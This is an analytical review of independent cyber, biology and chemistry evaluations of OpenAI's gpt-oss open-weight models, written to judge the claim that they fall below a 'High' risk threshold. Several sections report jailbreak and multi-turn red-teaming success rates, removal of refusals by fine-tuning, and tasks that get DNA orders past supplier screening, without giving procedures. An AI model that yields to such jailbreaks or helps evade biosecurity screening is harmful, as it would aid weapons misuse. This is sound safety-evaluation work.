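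None of these results contradicts OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss-120b is below High in cyber. They relate differently to the two parts of the definition of High.

The ransomware prototype automated only part of an operation, and it ran on undefended machines that the researchers already controlled. CAISI's benchmarks test single tasks, so they don't show how gpt-oss would do on a longer attack. In OpenAI's tests of longer attacks, no model could complete even the easy cyber ranges unaided.

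The outside results challenge the claim more on discovering and exploiting flaws, because OpenAI's tests used CTFs instead of real, previously unknown flaws. gpt-oss-20b can help find a serious flaw in an operating system, and gpt-oss solved 42% of CAISI's exploitation tasks. But the scanning tests used a flaw that Mythos had already found, and the exploitation tasks also used known flaws. None of the testers showed gpt-oss finding a new flaw and then exploiting it.

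Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI model, did well on individual hacking tasks but completed none of Irregular's full attack scenarios. OpenAI still treated the model as High, which Irregular describes as a cautious choice that early warning signs can trigger. The case for rating gpt-oss below High would therefore be weak if it rested only on the model's failure to complete cyber ranges.

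But gpt-oss is much weaker than GPT-5.3-Codex on individual tasks too. It scored 24 points below GPT-5 on Cybench and 23 points below it on CVE-Bench. According to Peters, OpenAI's own CVE-Bench score for its models rose from 40% to 80% between the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. GPT-5.3-Codex came later, so the stock gpt-oss is unlikely to have already been at the level that led OpenAI to use the High label.

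None of the outside tests used a maliciously fine-tuned model, so they can't show how much a hostile expert could gain by fine-tuning one. The scanner results suggest that improving the software used with the model may matter more than retraining it. OpenAI's fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss's CTF scores, while adding a checking stage made gpt-oss-20b's findings far easier to use.

### What a decisive range test would need

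The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network that would provide much better evidence. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the network, called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. AISI has published results on this network for newer open-weight models, but not for gpt-oss.

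AISI counts how many steps a model completes, so a failed run still provides information. A model that regularly stops at step 25 is much closer to being dangerous than one that stops at step 2, but both would score zero on a test that only counts complete attacks. The records don't always show why a model stops, though. It may lack a particular hacking skill, or it may be unable to keep track of a long task.

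Testers would need to run the larger gpt-oss model at high effort with its refusals removed, in a harness that supplies the tools and message format it was built to use. They should test both the stock model and a version fine-tuned for hacking. Otherwise, a failure could just reflect the kind of poor setup that lowered the model's scores elsewhere. They should include o3 and a model that OpenAI treats as High, and publish beforehand what result would count as crossing the threshold.

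The test network would also need active defenses. AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Success there would show that a model can carry out a long attack, but not that it can do so against the "reasonably hardened" targets in OpenAI's definition. Failure on an undefended network would be stronger evidence of safety, because real targets would usually be harder to attack.

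Testers would also need far more runs than usual to rule out occasional success. If a model fails in all n independent runs, the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten failures with no successes are consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%. Thirty failures, the number OpenAI recorded on each of its ranges, are consistent with a rate as high as 9.5%. An attacker with a 9.5% chance per attempt would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts. Lowering the upper limit below 1% would take about 300 runs, all of them failures. At the price Fort gives for gpt-oss-20b, 11 cents per million tokens, 300 runs of 100 million tokens each would cost about $3,300. The larger model would presumably cost more.

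## What independent biology and chemistry tests found

Outsiders have published much less about gpt-oss in biology than in hacking, although OpenAI found the model strongest in biology and its verdict there was closest. The fullest results come from two other AI developers, Meta and Reflection AI, each of which ran gpt-oss-120b for comparison while preparing to release an open-weight model of its own. Neither company was checking OpenAI's claim. They also did not fine-tune gpt-oss for harm, so their scores are for the model as released.

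Both companies defended their releases by arguing that their models were no more dangerous than those already available. The higher gpt-oss scored, the stronger that argument was, so any bias would probably have raised its scores.

SecureBio wrote several of the tests that the two companies used. In June 2026 it launched a public dashboard of its own results, which covers nine companies' models over more than three years and combines the scores into one index. The launch announcement includes no figures for gpt-oss.

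### Expert-level questions

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has the most detailed scores. The report is dated May 2026, but Meta last checked the web pages it cites in September 2025, so the tests probably took place within weeks of the gpt-oss release. Meta ran gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort and allowed up to 65,536 tokens per answer. It also ran common benchmarks to make sure its setup was not reducing the comparison models' performance. These precautions avoid the faults that spoiled several outside tests of the model's general ability.

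Three of Meta's tests come from SecureBio. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical work with viruses, especially troubleshooting failed experiments, and leaves out openly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) contains similar questions about the pathogens that biosecurity experts consider most open to misuse. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine molecular biology lab methods.

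Each VCT question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true one and no false one. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in 1,000 with ten. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

Meta and outside specialists also developed two private tests. They began with the laboratory work an attacker would need for dangerous bacteria, viruses and toxins, then substituted less harmful agents with similar properties. The BioKnowledge Proxy covers hands-on skills and failed experiments. In the BioProtocol Proxy, the model must predict, correct or complete steps in written procedures.

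The other tests in the table are public. BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, and WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. All scores are percentages, with 95% margins of error for gpt-oss.

| Test | Human experts | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text-only questions | 22.0 | 40.7 ± 8.3 | 27.3 | 25.7 |
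| HPCT | 31.0 | 48.1 ± 8.8 | 39.4 | 33.2 |
| MBCT | 33.0 | 47.4 ± 6.2 | 41.8 | 38.5 |
| BioKnowledge Proxy, one right answer | – | 76.5 ± 5.3 | 71.8 | 71.1 |
| BioKnowledge Proxy, several right answers | – | 42.2 ± 8.8 | 40.7 | 35.2 |
| BioProtocol Proxy | – | 50.3 ± 4.8 | 46.0 | 51.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | – | 25.0 ± 3.1 | 15.9 | 12.5 |
| WMDP, biology | – | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 86.4 | 83.2 |
| WMDP, chemistry | – | 73.3 ± 4.3 | 76.5 | 65.9 |

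On all three SecureBio tests, gpt-oss-120b beats the expert baseline by more than the margin of error. Its lead over the other two models is less impressive because neither reasons at length before answering. Meta did not include DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, the open-weight rivals in OpenAI's own tests.

gpt-oss scores slightly below Llama 4 Maverick on both parts of WMDP, which is public, but above it on every SecureBio and Meta test, which are private. Several of those leads are within the margins of error. Tuning gpt-oss to famous benchmarks, as some critics say OpenAI did, should have produced the opposite pattern. OpenAI's own earlier results on unpublished biology questions had also suggested that the model wasn't tuned this way.

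Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared 13 open-weight models that November. All 13 scored between 48.3% and 61% on the HPCT, so gpt-oss-120b did at least as well as it had in Meta's test. On a newer text-only version of the VCT with 107 questions, the top four models scored between 52% and 56.4%, and gpt-oss was not among them. Human experts averaged 21.1% on that version.

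Meta's setup was less suitable for tasks that require tools. In the same report, Meta gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 27.5% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, counting the best of ten attempts. CAISI measured 49.5%, apparently as an average over single attempts. Meta told the models never to use their built-in method of calling tools and stopped each attempt after 15 minutes. It also noticed gpt-oss giving general advice instead of carrying out the attack. Most of the biology tests involve no tools, so the tool restriction and the time limit should not affect them.

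### Refusals on ordinary and dangerous questions

Refusals hardly affected Meta's biology scores for gpt-oss-120b. The model refused none of the SecureBio questions, 0.6% of the WMDP biology questions and 3% to 4% of the BioKnowledge Proxy questions. Even if it had answered every refused question correctly, its score on the single-answer part of the BioKnowledge Proxy would have risen only from 76.5% to about 80%.

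The same model refused all of OpenAI's long-form questions about making a biological threat. The difference is probably that troubleshooting a failed experiment looks like routine lab work. Someone who can phrase a dangerous problem as a routine one may therefore get help from the unmodified model.

Some closed models refuse the same material more often. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the HPCT and GPT-5.4 refused 35%.

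Reflection AI also ran BioTIER, a SecureBio refusal test with 398 high-risk requests that a model should decline and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. gpt-oss-120b declined 61.3% of the high-risk requests, the third-highest rate of the 13 models, after Muse Glimmer (77.1%) and Reflection's own model, Beam (64.6%). None of the others passed 36%. gpt-oss-120b still gave some kind of substantive answer to about 150 of the high-risk requests, although BioTIER does not measure whether such answers are correct or useful. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports refusal rates from under 10% to almost 100% across 52 open and closed models.

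gpt-oss-120b was also one of three models that Reflection used as graders for BioTIER, so it helped to judge its own answers. The other two could outvote it.

### Finding mistakes in protocols

OpenAI's conclusion about biology depends mainly on gpt-oss being poor at debugging laboratory protocols, and outside evidence supports OpenAI on this point. In BioLP-Bench, the model reads a protocol containing one change that would ruin the experiment and harmless changes meant to distract. It has to say in its own words what is wrong, and another model grades the answer. The protocols cover 11 common techniques, such as DNA sequencing and infecting cells with a virus.

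gpt-oss-120b got 25.0% in Meta's run. OpenAI had measured 26.5% for the stock model on ProtocolQA and 23.0% on TroubleshootingBench. The three tests use different questions and graders, so the close agreement is partly luck. But they all ask for open-ended answers about faulty procedures, and in each the model fails about three times in four.

Meta also used tests from LAB-Bench, a collection of practical biology questions. Every model it tested scored below the human experts on the original, multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA and on SeqQA, which covers DNA and protein sequences. On LitQA, which covers research papers, the models did much better once Meta gave them a tool for searching the papers.

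Concordia AI, which runs a platform in China for monitoring AI risks, covered 15 developers in its report for the third quarter of 2025. According to its summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, outperformed human experts on BioLP-Bench. OpenAI had judged o4-mini to be below its High threshold a few months earlier, so in OpenAI's view a model can beat experts at one protocol test and still be below that threshold. The summary does not give a separate result for gpt-oss.

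Very few results are available for gpt-oss-20b. Wizwand's *Biological Reasoning on BioAlchemy*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists it at 52.8% on ProtocolQA, 18.1% on SeqQA and 7.3% on a set of questions about cloning DNA. The ProtocolQA score is twice what OpenAI measured for the larger gpt-oss-120b on its open-ended version of the test, which suggests that a list of possible answers helps a lot. The cloning score is lower than most people would get by guessing. Qwen3-8B, in the same table, scored 5.8% on those questions, so the most likely cause of the low scores is the test setup, perhaps a limit on answer length or a fault in reading the answers.

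### Biology tasks that need tools

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can carry out a piece of work, which written questions cannot show. It gives them a computer with biology software and three tasks. In Fragment Design, the model divides a DNA sequence into short pieces that a supplier could make and a laboratory could rejoin. Screening Evasion adds the requirement that the pieces get past the checks suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. In the last task, the model writes code for a laboratory robot that joins DNA.

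For comparison, Liu and colleagues hired biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience who could also program. The biologists had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. They averaged 33% on Fragment Design, 22% on Screening Evasion and 20% on the robot task. All eight models in the study beat the median expert on all three tasks, but the study did not include gpt-oss.

Reflection AI ran gpt-oss-120b and 12 other models on the first two tasks, Fragment Design and Screening Evasion, using ten DNA sequences for each task and three attempts per sequence. Fragment Design is now too easy to separate the better models. Eleven of the 13 models produced a valid design at least once for every sequence, and three, not including gpt-oss-120b, succeeded in every attempt. On Screening Evasion, no model averaged more than 46.2%.

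These results are harder to interpret than those from the written tests. A program checked the Fragment Design answers, but three language models, including gpt-oss-120b, graded Screening Evasion. Reflection averaged their marks, so one lenient grader could raise a score even if the other two disagreed. Passing also does not prove that a real supplier would accept the order, because the test used a local set of screening tools.

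SecureBio found that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards set a record on Screening Evasion, while the version OpenAI planned to launch refused the task.

### How closed models score on the same tests

gpt-oss-120b comes out close to the OpenAI models of its own generation. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which tested 27 models, found that o3 scored about twice as well as virologists on the text-only VCT. That would be roughly 44%, and gpt-oss's 40.7% is well within the margin of error. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) reports 87.4% on WMDP biology for o4-mini, against 86.3% for gpt-oss in Meta's run.

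Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's automated tests. Meta's figures suggest that gpt-oss was already near o3 on virology questions without fine-tuning or browsing.

Newer closed models are well ahead of gpt-oss-120b. In April 2026 SecureBio tested an unreleased version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The model scored 64.7% on the HPCT and 56.2% on the MBCT, higher than every human expert who had taken either test. gpt-oss-120b's score is about halfway between the expert baseline and GPT-5.5's score on the HPCT, and somewhat closer to GPT-5.5's on the MBCT.

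World-Class Biology, another SecureBio test, has 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and models answer in their own words. PhD biologists average below 14%, and GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. In Reflection AI's comparison, Kimi K3 came first with 47.9% and Qwen 3.8 Max second with 43.4%. gpt-oss-120b ranked below both, so it scored 43.4% at most. A different group tested GPT-5.5 and used different graders, but its lead of at least 9.8 points over gpt-oss-120b is probably real.

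GPT-5.5's best-known VCT score, 52.0%, is not comparable with gpt-oss's 40.7% because it comes from the full test of 322 questions, many of which include an image, such as a photograph of an experiment. The gpt-oss score covers only the 101 text questions, of which it answered about 41 correctly. The model cannot read images, and if it got every image question wrong, it would score about 13% on the full test.

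That 13% probably understates how much gpt-oss could help a user, because a user can describe a photograph in words. But a novice often won't know which details to describe.

### Chemistry

All five tests in OpenAI's model card are about biology. The gpt-oss models are weak at debugging biological protocols, but nobody has shown that they are equally weak at chemistry tasks such as working out why a synthesis failed.

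Meta and Reflection AI have filled only a little of this gap. Each used one chemistry test, the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP. The four-option multiple-choice questions cover topics such as synthesis, purification and obtaining materials. The question writers left out anything they considered too sensitive to publish, so the test measures background knowledge.

In Meta's test, gpt-oss-120b scored 73.3% and refused 1.7% of questions. Llama 4 Maverick scored 76.5%, and *SciTrust 2.0* reports 72.1% for o4-mini. These differences are too small to mean much. Neither Meta nor Reflection gives a score for human chemists, so it is unclear whether 73% is impressive.

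The 13 models in Reflection AI's test scored between 58.6% and 78.2%. Reflection gave each model the question followed by "Answer:" and recorded which of the four letters had the highest probability of being the next word. This test is quick and easy to repeat, but it doesn't let models reason before answering, and gpt-oss relies on long reasoning. Reflection's figures are therefore a poor guide to what gpt-oss could do at high effort.

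Concordia AI's summary reports that WMDP chemistry scores rose only slightly over a year and varied little between models. It also reports that only 30% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful chemistry requests in SOSBench-Chem.

The outside tests suggest that gpt-oss contains about as much knowledge of weapons-related chemistry as other models from the same period. Neither these tests nor OpenAI's own show whether it could guide someone through making a chemical weapon.

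### What the scores say about real danger

Few people dispute that current models beat experts on these written tests, but people disagree about how much that would help someone with little training. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* argues that expert-level troubleshooting is inherently dual-use because the same advice can rescue a vaccine project or a weapons project. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) also think the danger already exists, and they write that better benchmarks alone may not prevent a catastrophe.

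One problem is that many of the questions have become too easy. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each model. It found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. By that reasoning, gpt-oss's 86% on WMDP biology is much weaker evidence of danger than its scores on the VCT or BioLP-Bench.

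A more direct method is to give novices a model and see how far they get. Reflection AI did this with written plans and no laboratory work. It recruited 20 people with no scientific education and gave ten of them Beam and ten Kimi K3. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using only the assigned model. An expert graded the plans on 14 points.

Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Both models score more than twice as high as human experts on the text-only VCT, so a model can do very well on expert questions while most beginners who use it for an afternoon produce nothing of value.

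Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot support this, because every participant had an AI model. Measuring how much either model added would require a comparison group that had only the internet or a library. The participant who scored 56 also matters more than the 17 who scored zero if the concern is rare but catastrophic misuse.

The results also don't carry over directly to gpt-oss. Kimi K3 outscored gpt-oss on both the HPCT and the MBCT, so a complete beginner would probably do no better with gpt-oss. But OpenAI's definition of High concerns people with a basic technical background in a relevant field, and Reflection deliberately chose people without one. A trained biology student might ask better questions and notice more of the model's mistakes. Five hours is also far less time than a determined attacker could spend.

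A small experiment by Liu and colleagues is more worrying, though it did not test novices. They had o4-mini write code for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, and gave it the manufacturer's instructions for this routine procedure. A human assistant loaded the code, passed any error messages back to the model, and sent it photographs of the robot's work surface. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced the correct DNA. The model did better than in the simulated version of the task, probably because the assistant kept returning its errors until the code ran.

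Wallace and colleagues found gpt-oss-120b about level with o4-mini in biology, so gpt-oss-120b might achieve a similar result. However, o4-mini worked partly from photographs, while someone would have to describe the robot's layout to gpt-oss in words. The experiment also covered only one well-documented step, with the right equipment and materials already in place.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial in which novices used gpt-oss. A trial that matched OpenAI's definition would recruit people with basic laboratory training and give half of them gpt-oss with its refusals removed. The other half would have only the tools available in 2021. Such a trial would have to be large, because few novices in either group are likely to succeed. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

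n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, and the constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the standard 5% significance level. If the model raised the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people in each group, whereas Reflection had ten.

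## How far refusals and later fine-tuning change the picture

Almost every outside score for gpt-oss comes from the stock model, so refusals may be hiding some of its ability. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and scores s overall, its score on the questions it does answer is:

a = s / (1 − r)

The formula gives a fair estimate of how the model would score without refusals, provided the refused questions are no harder than the rest. If the refusal rate r is small, the correction is small. But if the model refuses everything, the score s is 0 and r is 1, so the formula becomes 0 divided by 0 and the test gives no information about ability. This happened on OpenAI's long-form questions about biological threats, where stock gpt-oss-120b scored 0% and the version without refusals scored 62.5%.

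Of their four main biology tests, Wallace and colleagues saw substantial refusals only on that one. On the other three, removing the refusals changed the score by four points or less, and lowered it on two of them. A stock score is therefore most misleading when the questions are openly about weapons. Most of the outside biology tests ask about what looks like ordinary laboratory work, and Meta found very few refusals on them, so refusals probably don't distort those scores much.

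The unmodified model never refused OpenAI's cyber tests, so refusals can't have lowered those scores. Refusals did limit gpt-oss-120b in the ransomware experiment.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a similar split in another open-weight model. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused during ten tasks that required building a working exploit. In both models, refusal seems to depend more on how a task is presented than on how useful the skill would be to an attacker.

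### How often gpt-oss answers malicious requests

In its September 2025 comparison, CAISI sent models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. DeepSeek R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of them, while the American reference models responded to 8%.

CAISI's announcement gives the 8% for a group of models and does not break it down by model or subject. If it is an equally weighted average of all four American models in the comparison, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, a rate it would reach only if the other three answered none. Ticong reports ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models on requests that included phishing and malware, but gives no separate rate for gpt-oss and none for biology or chemistry.

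NBC News got a very different result a few weeks later. Its reporters used one jailbreak prompt and got clear instructions from the two gpt-oss models in 243 of 250 attempts (97.2%), according to *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025). Across all the models it tested, NBC News obtained instructions on explosives, chemical agents, biological weapons and a nuclear bomb. The same prompt worked on o4-mini 93% of the time and on GPT-5-mini 49%, but GPT-5 declined in all 20 tests.

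The two results most likely differ because the tests used different jailbreaks, though the questions differed too. The higher figure is more relevant for an open-weight model, since an attacker needs only one prompt that works. NBC News reported its jailbreak to OpenAI, but a prompt that works on downloaded copies of gpt-oss will keep working.

### Cisco's tests of single messages and conversations

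Researchers at the networking company Cisco have measured the safeguards twice. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models, including gpt-oss-20b. In the single-turn test, they sent each model 1,024 separate hostile prompts. In the multi-turn test, another language model played the attacker and adjusted its approach during the conversation. A language model also judged whether the target had broken its safety rules.

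In 2026 Cisco published a second round of tests on both gpt-oss models. It also tested gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of variants that OpenAI tuned to classify content as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Test | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2025 | 6.35 | 39.66 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 18.07 | 79.65 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2026 | 14.17 | 79.59 |
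| gpt-oss-120b | 2026 | 7.24 | 61.22 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 2026 | 17.55 | 91.84 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 2026 | 12.33 | 78.57 |

The single-turn figures are close to OpenAI's own. According to Chang and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b followed its rules 96.0 to 98.2% of the time in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, so about 2 to 4% of attempts succeeded. The safeguards fail more often in long conversations. In the 2026 round, attackers succeeded against the larger model in more than half of them.

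The two rounds of results for gpt-oss-20b are hard to reconcile. Its multi-turn rate doubled, from half of DeepSeek V3.1's rate to almost the same, although the public weights had not changed. Chance can't explain a change of 40 points. All four multi-turn percentages from 2026 match a whole number of successes out of 98, so Cisco probably held 98 conversations with each model, which would give a margin of error of about 8 points for gpt-oss-20b. Cisco does not explain the difference, but a new set of attacks or a different judge could have caused it. Chang and colleagues had warned that anyone repeating their tests might get different results.

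Cisco sells software that protects AI models from such attacks, so it benefits commercially from high success rates. Its tests also cover a much wider range of threats than the dispute over gpt-oss. The 2025 round covered 102 kinds of threat, and a model could fail by revealing its hidden instructions. Only 65 of the 1,024 single-turn prompts concerned malicious code. Neither round gives a separate result for biology or chemistry.

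### The public red-teaming challenge

On the day it released the models, OpenAI opened a contest with a $500,000 prize fund for people who found new safety problems in gpt-oss-20b. Topics of interest included deception, hidden motivations, sabotage and reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut to a high score without doing the task (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). Entrants had three weeks to submit up to five problems each, and several judges came from OpenAI.

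The contest could not have tested the below-threshold claim, which is mainly about gpt-oss-120b. The organisers also asked entrants to find new kinds of misbehaviour, not to measure skill in biology or hacking.

In *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried 90 harmful prompts from three public collections on gpt-oss-20b. The model complied with 3 of the unmodified prompts (3.3%) and with 40 (44.4%) under one of the team's attacks.

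They also found that when the software always picked the most likely next token, the model repeated itself endlessly on 162 of 200 prompts from a public jailbreak benchmark. The model gave no harmful answer in these cases, but it hadn't refused either, so a careless tester could mistake the fault for caution. A user can also change the token-selection setting.

### Willingness and ability

All these rates measure how often a model goes along with a harmful request, not whether its answer would help anyone. In Cisco's tests, gpt-oss-20b complied more often than gpt-oss-120b, although it is the weaker model on nearly all of OpenAI's tests. Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has about one billion parameters, had the lowest multi-turn rate in the 2025 round, at 25.86%. Chang and colleagues credit Google's emphasis on safety, but a model that small would be of little use to an attacker even if it never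 refused.

NBC News had Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, read ten of gpt-oss-120b's replies to questions about making bioweapons. Many of the individual steps looked correct, but they seemed to come from different sources, and Batalis thought they would be unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions.

This seems at odds with the refusal-free model's high score on OpenAI's long-form questions, but the different marking methods may explain it. Under OpenAI's rubric, a reply could earn many of the points by containing the right elements even if they don't fit together, while Batalis judged whether the whole would work. Ten replies judged by one reader are limited evidence, though, and a real user could ask follow-up questions.

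Jailbreaking may also make a model's answers worse. CAISI found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. If gpt-oss behaves the same way, the replies Batalis read were worse than what it could produce without refusals. OpenAI's anti-refusal training doesn't appear to have this drawback, since it didn't lower the model's score on graduate-level science questions.

A low compliance rate doesn't measure what an open-weight model can do after someone has trained its refusals away. CAISI describes the results in its GLM-5.2 report as a lower bound because they cover misuse "through prompting alone". The gap between 94% and 8% in its earlier comparison matters to a business that wants to run an unmodified model safely. Refusals may also stop some casual misuse, but they would not stop an expert, or a novice who downloads a version that an expert has altered.

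Removing hazardous material from the training data is a different kind of safeguard because it aims to limit what a model can do. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the data for a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models kept them from acquiring skills that served as harmless stand-ins for bioweapons work. It also says the defining challenge for the safety of open models is that later users can modify them in any way.

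OpenAI filtered its data as well, but the 62.5% score suggests that a lot of relevant material got through the filter. The anti-refusal training was not meant to teach gpt-oss any biology, so most of the knowledge behind that score was presumably in the model when OpenAI released it.

### Outside tests of modified versions

No outside group appears to have published biology, chemistry or cyberattack scores since the release for a gpt-oss model that was maliciously fine-tuned or had its refusals removed. SecureBio's tests before the release used a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned. As a result, no one appears to have independently reproduced OpenAI's central claim about what malicious fine-tuning could achieve.

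Some groups may have privately tried to make the model more dangerous, and any that succeeded would have good reason not to say how.

Two published studies come close to testing how modifying gpt-oss affects its skill in biology or hacking, but neither measures that skill. *AISA* (2026), which tests a defence against jailbreaks, measures how models respond to harmful prompts. It lists gpt-oss among the model families for which it used the standard version, an "uncensored" one or both. Cisco's second round of tests covers versions that OpenAI itself had retrained, but measures only their willingness to answer harmful prompts.

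ICLR 2026 accepted Wallace and colleagues' paper after peer review. Reviewers at such conferences judge the methods and reasoning but don't normally repeat the training.

Outsiders could not exactly repeat OpenAI's training, because OpenAI used in-house software and data and described the process only in general terms to avoid helping attackers.

Repeating part of the test is more realistic than repeating all of it. Removing refusals accounted for 62.5 of the 71.5 points the model eventually gained on the long-form questions, so if OpenAI shared those questions, a group could check most of that result without training the model on biology.

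But the verdict in biology depends much more on protocol debugging, and it is still unclear whether better training data would have raised the score there. Outsiders could test this safely, because finding mistakes in ordinary laboratory procedures is a harmless skill and the original dataset is public. A large improvement would show that OpenAI's training had not brought out the model's full ability. A failure to improve the score would be weaker evidence that it had, since the outside team might have trained the model badly.

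Even a successful replication would cover only the kind of attacker OpenAI had in mind. The review did not cover better-resourced groups that retrain the model and release it again, like the start-up in METR's example. Wallace and colleagues accept that training for ordinary science or security work could unintentionally increase dangerous skills.

Such retraining might also weaken the refusals. In Cisco's 2026 round of tests, multi-turn attacks succeeded more often against both gpt-oss-safeguard models than against the standard models of the same size, by 17 points for the larger and 12 for the smaller. This happened even though OpenAI had tuned the safeguard models for safety work, but the case is unusual because OpenAI does not recommend them for chat.

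An attacker could start from a version of gpt-oss that another group had already improved. OpenAI's simulated attacker started from gpt-oss as OpenAI had built it, so the tests don't set an upper bound on what someone could do by building on another group's work.

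## Whether comparison with other models is the right test

Much of the dispute over gpt-oss is about what a developer must show before publishing a model's weights. OpenAI's fallback argument relies on marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what existing models already make possible. Critics such as Greenblatt give more weight to absolute risk, the harm a model could enable whatever else is available. The two standards can conflict. If ten equally dangerous models are already public, releasing an eleventh adds very little marginal risk, even though its absolute risk is as high as that of the others.

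OpenAI's definition of High is closer to the absolute standard, because it compares a model with the tools available in 2021, not with other chatbots. A comparison with DeepSeek or Qwen can therefore show that releasing gpt-oss does little extra harm even if OpenAI was wrong to judge it below High, but it can't show that the judgement was right.

### The marginal-risk argument

The argument needs four premises:

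1. A developer should answer only for the harm its release adds.
2. Attackers could already download models about as capable as gpt-oss.
3. Without gpt-oss, attackers would use those models and do about as well.
4. Publishing gpt-oss does not make later, more dangerous releases more likely.

If all four hold, keeping the weights private would have protected almost nobody, and researchers and businesses would have lost a useful model.

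Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, because nobody can do much about an open-weight model once it is released. They don't explain the connection, but presumably they mean that nobody can withdraw the rival models either, so attackers will always have them. The same fact is also a reason for caution, since a company can't correct a misjudgement about published weights as it can with a closed model.

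Marginal risk is at least easier to measure. Two models that take the same test are tested on the same flawed questions, and nobody has to decide what score would make a model dangerous. Inflated scores also matter less if both models' scores are inflated. When a reader complained in the comments on *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* that OpenAI had tuned the model to benchmarks, Greenblatt replied that he thought rival developers had done the same to some extent. That affects the comparison but not how capable gpt-oss is in absolute terms.

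There is fairly good evidence that other models were already close to gpt-oss in biology. OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss for harm, and Wallace and colleagues expected most other differences in setup to favour gpt-oss as well, so a model that tied with it was probably stronger. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little, but it also implies a higher absolute risk, because the open-weight models already public in August 2025 were probably more dangerous than their scores in OpenAI's tests suggest.

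It is less certain that attackers would have switched to another model. CAISI reported that, a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads as gpt-oss and 10% as many as DeepSeek R1 at the same age. By those figures, people downloaded gpt-oss more than twice as often as R1 in the first month. Most of them presumably had harmless aims. Still, gpt-oss runs on much cheaper hardware than R1, so R1 is not a full substitute for it even where the two score the same. A well-funded attacker could rent the hardware for R1, but a novice working alone might not be able to.

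### Small steps and a race to the bottom

Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against relying on marginal risk alone. They write that a series of open-weight releases could move the frontier to High or even Critical without any single release being a clear jump.

By OpenAI's own figures, this could happen within three releases. On TroubleshootingBench, stock gpt-oss-120b scored 4.6 points above DeepSeek R1, the best of its open-weight rivals. The fine-tuned version scored 25.7%, against OpenAI's indicative threshold of 36.4%. Three more 4.6-point gains would cross that threshold, and each developer could truthfully say that its release had added little.

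Other developers have already used gpt-oss for such comparisons. Meta compared its own open-weight model with three others, including gpt-oss-120b, to argue that it was no more dangerous than those already available. gpt-oss-120b scored highest of the three on six of the nine biology and chemistry tests, so its release made Meta's argument easier to make. This counts against the premise that publishing gpt-oss had no effect on later releases, although Meta might well have published its model anyway.

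If everyone shows only that a new model is close to the last one, nobody has to show that the first was safe, and any error about its safety also carries forward to later models.

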